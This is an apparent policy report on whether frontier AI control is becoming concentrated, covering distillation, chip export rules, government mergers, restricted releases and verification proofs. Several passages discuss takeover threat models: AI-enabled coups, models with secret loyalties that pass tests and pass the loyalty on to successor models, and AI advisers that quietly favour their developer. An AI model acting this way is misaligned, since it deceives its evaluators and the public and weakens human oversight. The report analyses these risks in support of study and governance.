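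Epoch AI expects the leading developers to innovate at least as quickly as followers, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Followers still have reason to innovate, because their compute is scarce and a risky idea that fails costs less in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek, for example, found several ways of saving compute.

Rivals can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Simply knowing that something is possible encourages rivals to put effort into it.

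But a follower that learns a leader's method on release day may still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps advancing meanwhile. Leaders copy too, especially from open-weight developers, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if copying told them most of what they needed to know.

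Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising option because the follower pays only for access to the stronger model's answers, while the leader pays to develop it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

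It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3's developers used distillation in a process that beat the best open models of similar size with a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's savings in this case, because the process included other improvements. It tentatively concludes from this and similar evidence that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further across a broad range of skills. The savings can be far larger on a narrow skill such as school-competition mathematics.

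The student also performs worse than its teacher, and the gap is larger for small students. DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. On a test of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 percent, the 32-billion-weight version 94 percent, and the 1.5-billion-weight version 84 percent. On a test of graduate-level science, the same three models scored 72, 62 and 34 percent. The mathematics scores alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability the smallest model kept.

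A leader can also reserve its best model for its own staff or selected customers, leaving followers to distil from a weaker one. Lambert argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Followers then have to build their own practice tasks and pay for their own models' attempts at them.

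Overall, Epoch AI guesses that followers can shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but probably can't close it. For example, if distillation made their compute go four times as far, they would still face a 2.5-fold gap. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this conclusion.

A rough calculation supports the idea that followers make up much of the gap. According to Korinek and Vipra, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so it takes around 20 months to grow tenfold. If only compute mattered, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 20 months behind them. The best open models are only three to six months behind on general tests. Some of the difference may arise because these tests overstate how good open models are, or because the developers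 of open models devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. But even if the true lag were twice as long as measured, it would be well under 20 months.

Lambert finds it surprising that the leaders' advantage in compute has not produced a growing margin. He has suggested that one reason may be that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement. A constant tenfold gap in compute would then produce a steady lead. This explanation has fit the record better than Buterin's model so far, though AI-assisted research is too recent for the record to rule out an accelerating lead.

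### How a bust could leave fewer firms

An investment bust could concentrate power further, because the firms that have spent the most are also among those most able to survive it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a collapse like that of the railroads unless regulators act first.

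American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Fortune (2026) reports that spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of the economy. Until recently, investors were reassured that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the AI boom out of their own profits. Those profits make the four less likely to fail, but they don't protect the developers and cloud companies that depend on raising new money. If that funding stopped, those developers and cloud companies would have to sell their chips and models and let their staff go, mostly to the same four, because few others would have the cash.

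Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this boom lacks the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier ones widely. If AI is profitable, data-centre owners can take much of the gain from the developers who rent from them. If it isn't, those owners can consolidate the industry. Open-weight models are a possible exception, because anyone could keep using them after their developers failed. A bust might also make used chips cheap enough for newcomers, but someone would still have to pay for the next generation of models.

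### Competition law, public compute and forced sharing

Competition law is best suited to stopping large firms from adding to the advantages that scale already gives them. In 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to examine these disguised takeovers, along with exclusive contracts between cloud companies and developers. They also suggest common technical standards that would let business customers change models easily. Easier switching would also help outside the industry, since the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that people who expect productivity gains from AI assume that users can switch to the best product at low cost.

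Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets. The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for very large platforms, but Korinek and Vipra point out that a company has to meet its criteria for three years before the rules apply. A company that first met the criteria in December 2023, when GPT-4 was still the leading model, would not be covered until December 2026.

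Breaking up a developer is also less attractive when its size lowers costs. In the worked example, splitting the single firm into five would raise average cost from $2 to $6. Vipra and Korinek instead propose regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access for customers. This would let the public keep the savings from scale but leave the developer in control of the model.

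Public compute programmes use taxpayers' money to cover part of the fixed cost F for researchers who could not afford it. Korinek and Vipra suggest that programmes such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supports university researchers, could keep more of them in academia. This would weaken the talent loop and help people study and improve models that are behind the frontier. Producing an independent frontier model would be harder, because a public programme would have to compete with the leading companies' spending on chips and data centres.

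Buterin favours measures that force technology to spread. Existing examples include the European Union's requirement that devices share a common charging port, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax on proprietary products that would fall to zero if the maker shared the underlying technology. In his model, each measure increases the share of the lead that followers recover every year. Korinek and Vipra make similar proposals for AI. Developers would have to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, which would act directly on the intelligence feedback loop.

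However, a developer has less reason to pay for expensive research if rivals receive the results immediately. Delaying disclosure, or paying the developer for it, would reduce this problem but keep the leader ahead for longer. Sharing knowledge also doesn't give followers more chips. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute even if followers understood every new method on the day of its release, so forced sharing would probably need public compute alongside it. Published research would also reach developers in rival countries, which governments may not accept.

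## How do security fears and state rivalry concentrate control further?

Even if compute became cheap enough for every university to afford a frontier training run, developers would still keep dangerous capabilities from most customers. Governments would still be reluctant to let research reach rival countries and would still try to hold those rivals back. Some officials would still want to combine the leading projects into one. Verification could ease these pressures only to the extent that they come from distrust.

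### Restricting the most capable models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. It gave nearly 50 organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

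Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Willison (2026) noted that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared more large-scale cyberattacks that year. The company expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, and it wanted software makers to fix what flaws they could before then.

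Anthropic has since relaxed the restriction. In November 2026 it released one model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Some observers doubted the original announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company also publicized a model's dangers while withholding it. Outsiders without access had little way to judge whether Anthropic was being careful or advertising.

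Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. One example is an Anthropic policy that could worsen the answers given to customers who seemed to be training competing models, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make the decision.

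Konwinski also thinks closed research is less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find and correct mistakes. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He admits its budget would not match those of the largest developers.

Konwinski's objection is hardest to defend in the hacking case, since releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day. It is much stronger against the policy on competing models, whose most obvious beneficiary was Anthropic.

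Verification could widen access to dangerous capabilities a little. Anthropic can already read customers' requests, but a request to find a weak point in a web browser looks the same whether it comes from the browser's maker or a thief. A company could use a digital signature to show that it controls the software it wants to test, which might let Anthropic approve thousands of organisations instead of hundreds. But no proof can show what an engineer will later do with the technique, and Anthropic would still decide whose credentials to accept.

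Secretly worsened answers are easier to deal with, because a proof that each answer came from the agreed model, run in the agreed way, would expose any change. Anthropic could still refuse to serve those customers, but it would have to do so openly.

A developer's power to restrict a capability also ends once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with a June version of Mythos within about five months, at least on AISI's simulated networks. How long a leading developer can choose who gets a capability therefore depends on how quickly others can follow, and the United States is trying to slow some of them.

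### Keeping compute from rivals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. In August 2026, a US agency was still working out how they did it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A rule against much of this renting came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued it, though BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Its main condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China,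 Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Data centres networked to work as one count as one. Chinese companies reportedly rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. To stay under the limit, they would have to spread these across some 1,300 unconnected data centres, which would be of little use for a large training run.

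The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States that file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limits on remote access.

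Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot's models keep arriving about two months behind the leader, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and nobody else releases a better open model in between, then with a release every six months the best open model's lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release and average five. With a release every year, it would grow to fourteen months and average eight.

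That is a forecast of what a complete cut-off would do. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The cause of delays is also hard to isolate. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, missed the planned November release of its next flagship model partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, according to one of the newspaper's sources. The chip rule could now push that model into 2027.

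Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how far such controls could widen the gap between the two countries. If the United States strictly enforced the rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew its licences for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, its compute in 2027 would be twelve times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. By 2030 the gap would be from five to seventeen times, depending mainly on how many chips China could make itself.

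Rhodium Group also considers a softer policy that lets Chinese companies rent American compute from US hyperscalers. The gap would then fall from seven times in 2027 to three or five times by 2030. This would spread compute more evenly between countries, but it would also give the largest American cloud companies another group of customers that they, or their government, could cut off.

Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, reported in July that China was considering tighter controls of its own on exports of AI and chip technology and on foreign acquisitions of its start-ups. Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, so controls that covered weights would affect developers in every country.

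The licence requirement for the five countries exists largely because it is hard to check who uses the chips. An American exporter can't easily tell whether a data centre in Malaysia serves local banks or a Chinese AI company, so the rule treats most buyers there as suspect. A chip that reliably reported its location would help against smuggling, but it would not show whose model it was training. Operators would also have to prove who their customers were and who owned those customers, which requires company records as well as cryptography.

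Better checks would not lift the restrictions on China itself, because the United States wants to deny Chinese developers compute, and proof that a customer was Chinese would help it do so. But verification might weaken one of the motives for the policy. Rhodium Group describes an argument, made by Anthropic among others, that the United States can slow its own frontier development only if something slows China too. If each country could confirm that the other had slowed down, export controls would be less necessary for that purpose.

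### Merging projects under a government

A government could go further and merge its leading developers. Supporters hope a merger would reduce the pressure to skimp on safety in order to release first, since a single Western project would have no Western competitor. Pooled compute could also extend the American lead over China, leaving more time for caution later. The government could concentrate its best protection against spies on one organisation. Some supporters add that each extra project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system, and they would welcome the delays that bureaucracy brings.

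*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought is unsure that a merger would reduce haste or improve security. Regulation could restrain haste without a merger, and competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model. A very large project could also be harder to protect, because it would have more staff and buildings for spies to target.

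Forethought's greatest concern about centralising AI development is the concentration of power. When there are several developers, rivals have the expertise and motive to expose secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. They also have to sell good models to keep their customers. A government could order a single project to sell access widely and accept outside checks, but those in charge could later ignore or reverse the order. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", and it thinks anyone very confident that a merger would be good is mistaken.

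Forethought also does not think a merger is inevitable. High training costs need not leave only one project, since two can break even when revenue is more than double the training cost. A government could also limit a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers another possibility, joint development by several governments. A Forethought research note tentatively finds the idea feasible and desirable and includes a draft treaty. Both publications are closer to work in progress than finished research. Member governments could watch one another, which is an advantage over a purely national project, but the project might have no outside competitor of similar strength.

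A merger could also leave one company with much of the control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which the US government combines all American AI development because it fears China. The leading company gets three of the nine seats on the governing council and provides its security systems and AI advisers. The other members then receive their information through systems that quietly further the company's interests.

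By early December 2026 the United States had not merged or nationalised its AI developers. A congressional commission on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, but finds them useful as a warning against giving single individuals enormous responsibility. The heads of AI companies already have a good deal of responsibility, and a merger could leave their decisions to even fewer people.

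In practice, the government has mostly asked for information and promises. In September 2026, AI executives signed an accord with President Trump that he called "morally binding". In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, the task force set a deadline of about mid-February 2027 for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It plans a system for developers to report security breaches and other incidents, and it has commissioned a report on AI risks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

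Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and officials have held preliminary talks with developers about federal stakes or profit-sharing. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous should not belong to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, weakening competition.

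The argument for a merger depends on distrust mainly when it comes to racing. Each government fears that the other is further ahead than it appears or would not slow down if asked. Verified limits might ease that fear, but verification would not stop spies from stealing weights or give separate developers the advantages of pooled compute.

### Rules that protect the leaders

Even if governments leave developers separate, licences and safety rules can favour the largest. Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a developer's size, so it adds to the fixed cost F. A $50 million compliance programme adds 0.5 percent to a $10 billion research and training budget, but 50 percent to a $100 million one. A law can exempt small developers, but a growing developer then has to start paying for compliance just as it begins to challenge the leaders.

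Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns that fear of losing control of AI may lead people to accept control by a few. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that some people worry so much about the risks that they would trade a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley takes this to refer to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants stronger regulation. Both men lead companies that keep their best models closed, so each has a commercial interest in this debate, but that does not settle whether a given safety rule justifies the harm it does to competition.

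The chip rule protects American companies. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia can receive advanced chips without the new country licence as long as someone files the reports, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips. Both still face the limit on serving Chinese customers. The exemption uses the location of a company's headquarters as a substitute for checking what its machines do. If the Malaysian operator could prove whom it served as reliably as the American one, concern about diversion would no longer justify treating them differently.

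Safety licences could concentrate control in a similar way. A regulator that can't check how a developer trained a model may approve only companies it already knows. If it could check, it might accept any applicant that passed. But an expensive proof of training is a fixed cost, and a law that required one could keep out the small developers it was supposed to admit.

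## Is concentrated control of AI dangerous, or safer than dispersal?

Export controls, restricted releases and safety licences all leave fewer people in control of advanced AI. Whether that concentration is worth accepting depends on whether a few people with a large lead in AI could do more harm than many people with equal access to it.

### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep producing and paying taxes. Any of them can refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that this need for cooperation limits how extreme a project can get, because invading a country or launching a coup takes a lot of willing people. Legitimate projects also take a lot of people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed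 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

AI labour could remove the limit. If AI systems could do this work as well as people, anyone with enough chips could run millions of copies. Developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders, as 80,000 Hours recommends, but whoever controls the training could leave that out.

Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders also depend on a much smaller group. Generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials can remove a head of state, and a board can remove a chief executive. If loyal AI systems replaced these people too, fewer people within the leading organisation would hold power, in addition to power being held by fewer organisations.

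All of this assumes AI that can do most human work, including the work of soldiers and police. Hadshar said that if AI had stopped improving in December 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, of a kind that has happened before.

### Coups, wealth and confusion

Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, which describes how a group could turn AI labour into political control by seizing institutions, growing rich enough to bypass them, or making it hard for everyone else to see what is going on.

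Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined how AI could be used to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the simplest case, which requires no deception, a head of state replaces soldiers with AI systems trained to obey that leader instead of the law. In another, a small group has enough of an advantage in strategy, persuasion or weapons design to overpower a government from outside. Hackers could also take over or disable another country's military AI.

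Secret loyalties are harder to detect in advance. Suppose the head of an AI company orders staff to train a model that serves the head's interests but behaves normally until a chance arises. The model passes its tests, and a defence ministry buys it. The company also uses the model to help build the next one, and the model trains the loyalty into its successor. After a few generations, the army could depend on systems that would side with the company in a crisis, and most of the company's engineers might not know. A foreign spy with access to the training process could do the same. So far, researchers have only produced models with simple hidden objectives, which are easy to detect.

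Small groups have taken over governments before, even without better technology. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They won because the rest of the army did not intervene, and an army of AI systems might obey an order not to intervene. However, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and an automated one requires weapons that armies may be slow to adopt. Forecasters on the website Metaculus give a 30 percent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country.

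Power could also become concentrated through the economy, without a coup. About half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If much of that went to AI companies instead, governments would get their revenue from those companies and would have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and content. Hadshar compares this to oil-rich autocracies, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

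In the extreme case, one company or country comes to produce more than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns 1 percent of world output. A company that did would need about 48 years to reach half of world output if its output grew 10 percent a year faster than everyone else's, and less than seven years if it doubled every year relative to everyone else's. It would also have to keep its technology from spreading for all that time, and the government of the country where its data centres were could seize them, a possibility that protects people from the company but not from that government.

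Interference with public understanding is the least studied route to concentrated power, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it would be enough on its own. It could be deliberate, such as lobbying campaigns that AI tailors to each member of Congress. It could also happen without a plan, if events move too fast for people to follow without AI advisers and those advisers favour the companies that built them. Hadshar worries most about biased AI advice to journalists and judges, who have to notice an abuse before they can stop it.

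She described to Qureshi how the routes might combine in the United States. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Most people are richer than before but have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best benefits. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. No step breaks a law, which makes the scenario more plausible than a robot army but harder to test, because its early stages would look much like ordinary lobbying and inequality.

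### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People who favour concentration usually worry about what individuals could do with dangerous technology. A few people would destroy a city if they could, even if it killed them, and mostly the difficulty stops them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but students would work out the secret and people would hide some of the materials. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious to destroy many cities.

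Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so that continued technological development will eventually make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

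The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals before they act;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake;
- people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Punishment doesn't deter people in the last group. Bostrom thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or more than 8,000 worldwide.

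His general remedy is far more preventive policing and far stronger global governance. As an example of such policing, he describes a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance is meant to restrain states, which might otherwise rush to use a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. He thinks AI is one of the technologies that could lead to such a weapon.

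The argument depends on the hypothesis, which Bostrom regards as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether surveillance and world government would be worth their dangers.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the easy bomb would be an open-weight model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Bostrom suggests a narrower protection for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody could buy a DNA synthesis machine. A hosted AI model already works similarly, since its developer can refuse requests and keep records of them. This supports leaving particular dangerous capabilities to a few providers, but it doesn't show that one company or government should control all advanced AI.

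### One controller, five or a thousand

Putting more people in control of powerful AI can raise the risk of a disaster while lowering the risk of a takeover. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each holder of a powerful AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that nobody else can prevent. Each also has a 10 percent chance of supporting a takeover, which succeeds only if all the holders support it. If the holders act independently, going from one holder to two raises the yearly risk of disaster from 1 percent to about 2 percent and lowers the risk of a takeover from 10 percent to 1 percent.

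| Holders | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Chance of a successful takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | effectively zero |

Increasing the number of holders from one to five nearly eliminates the danger of a takeover but makes disaster about five times as likely. With a thousand holders, disaster is almost certain, and the danger of a takeover is only slightly lower than with five. On these numbers, a handful of holders who can restrain one another looks better than either a monopoly or complete dispersal.

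Real developers are less independent than this. Five American companies answer to the same government, and a secret loyalty in one widely used model could affect them all. Competition can also make each developer more dangerous. If the rush to release first raised each one's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1 to 3 percent, the chance that at least one of five would cause a disaster in a given year would be 14 percent.

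This pressure is one reason some people want to merge developers. Regulators can also inspect three companies more thoroughly than three hundred, and three can more easily agree to slow down. 80,000 Hours adds that war between great powers would no longer be a risk if one country held all the power.

But somebody has to win that position first. If companies and governments believe the winner will control everything, they have more reason to take risks and to sabotage one another. 80,000 Hours can't tell whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall. The answer probably depends on whether one party already has control or several are still fighting for it.

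### Making defence available to everyone

Vitalik Buterin (2025) would rather make attacks less effective than reduce the number of people capable of them. *d/acc* calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In its example, set in 2042, a dangerous new virus appears. Within a day, cheap air testers can detect it. Ventilation and filters already slow its spread, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends in two months without compulsory measures.

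Buterin opposes decentralising AI unless the effort also emphasises defence. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, the result is either catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

With the invented numbers above, defences would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 disasters to make a thousand holders as safe as one. Clean indoor air might come close for some viruses, because it works even when nobody knows who released them. Bostrom doubts that any protective technology can make nuclear explosions tolerable. Defence can also depend on a period of concentrated control, as when Anthropic gave software makers a head start with Mythos.

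Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his original proposal was that better air and safer software might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

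Buterin suggests that industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company. Any one of them could still halt the whole industry by refusing to sign. The scheme would also be much easier to introduce while only a few companies design the chips, so it would benefit from the concentration he wants to reduce.

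### Errors and abuses at the centre

Bostrom's remedy assumes that the people in charge are safer than the people they watch. Buterin answers that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites the Covid pandemic, which may have come from government-funded research, and the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks a military is the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. His examples in an earlier essay, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, are Stalin and Mao, who deliberately caused some of history's worst catastrophes.

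Many people seem to share his distrust. *Import AI 351* (Clark, 2023) reports that Buterin ran nine polls on Twitter, and in each one most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by a single company, government or international body. Clark calls the polls "extremely unscientific", and respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose a delay.

Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, people might never get to try an alternative.

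Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, rivals defeated the regime, or enough people stopped cooperating. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken all three of these limits. A government run by AI systems could keep following a dead leader's wishes. A regime that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies. Strikes would achieve nothing if AI did all the work. Even well-meaning rulers could do lasting harm by making their own moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians would have done.

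Some people are less worried about concentrated control of AI, because rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to repress anyone, and AI might make everybody rich. 80,000 Hours finds neither argument very convincing, since in both cases most people would still depend on the rulers' goodwill.

Irreversibility is an argument against publishing weights as well as against concentrating power, though supporters of dispersal often treat it as supporting only their side. Published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a government that restricts a model too tightly can release it later, unless the government has become too powerful for anyone to force it to. This favours caution about releasing the most dangerous weights now, and about any arrangement that would let the people who hold them avoid being removed later.

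### Would power stay distributed anyway?

Extreme concentration may never happen. Self-improving AI may run into limits before anyone gains a lasting lead. People who fear that AI won't reliably follow instructions may be reluctant to stage a coup with it. Above all, nearly everyone, including most of today's powerful people, would lose from extreme concentration and so has good reason to prevent it.

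Hadshar considers that last objection the strongest. She replies that people with a common interest can still fail to act on it. They may notice too late, a war or mass unemployment may distract them, or the winners may buy off the people best placed to resist.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the rapid social change that much of the worry depends on. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly society changes. For example, a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, however fast AI discovers it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

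They are also sceptical about AI that improves itself. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's findings at Anthropic point the other way, but Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended research and work that a computer can check, which could explain the difference.

If they are right, a developer with a large technical lead would still have to wait for armies, ministries and companies to adopt its systems, which would give rivals and legislatures time to respond. This delay would make a sudden takeover much less likely. It would help less against the slow hollowing-out of democracy that Hadshar describes, which could take decades.

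Slow organisations also protect people. An army that needs thousands of officers to approve and carry out an order is inefficient, but those officers might refuse. Reforms that remove bottlenecks could also remove some of these checks. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change substantially, so they would have to distinguish delays that only waste time from those that give someone a chance to refuse.

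### Dispersal of use, weights or oversight

Much of the disagreement narrows once people specify what they want to disperse.

Wide use of AI is the least controversial form of dispersal. 80,000 Hours wants developers to share their best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. Someone persuaded by Bostrom could accept this as long as monitored providers handled the dangerous requests.

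People disagree more sharply about whether to publish model weights. Bostrom's argument implies that no one should publish a model that would let an individual kill millions. Hadshar prefers several competing developers to one project, perhaps all under contract to an international body modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. 80,000 Hours also wants better security for weights, which would slow their spread but make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model.

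Buterin is more open to publication. He proposes a legal "tax" on control that would require developers to use part of their control over their models for public purposes unless they give that control up. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they focus more on helping society withstand misuse than on keeping weights secret.

Dispersed oversight has the broadest support. Even in Bostrom's surveillance state, people and AI systems watch the officers who watch everyone else. The dispute is over who should oversee AI companies, because the power to inspect and direct them would help officials stop a company from seizing power but could also help them seize it themselves. Hadshar therefore wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not just the executive, to have frontier AI. They would also need access to the developers' models, since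 an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show could miss a model's secret loyalty.

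## What can a zero-knowledge proof show about an AI model, and at what cost?

Outside auditors usually can't read a company's weights or watch its model run. A zero-knowledge proof would let the company convince them that a particular model gave a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two kinds of deception that such proofs would expose. A service that passes customers' questions to AI models may secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker may tamper with the answer on its way back.

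Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model answered a question. It multiplies the cost of inference by 70 to 95, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proofs of training multiply the cost by a thousand or more.

### From the weights to a checked answer

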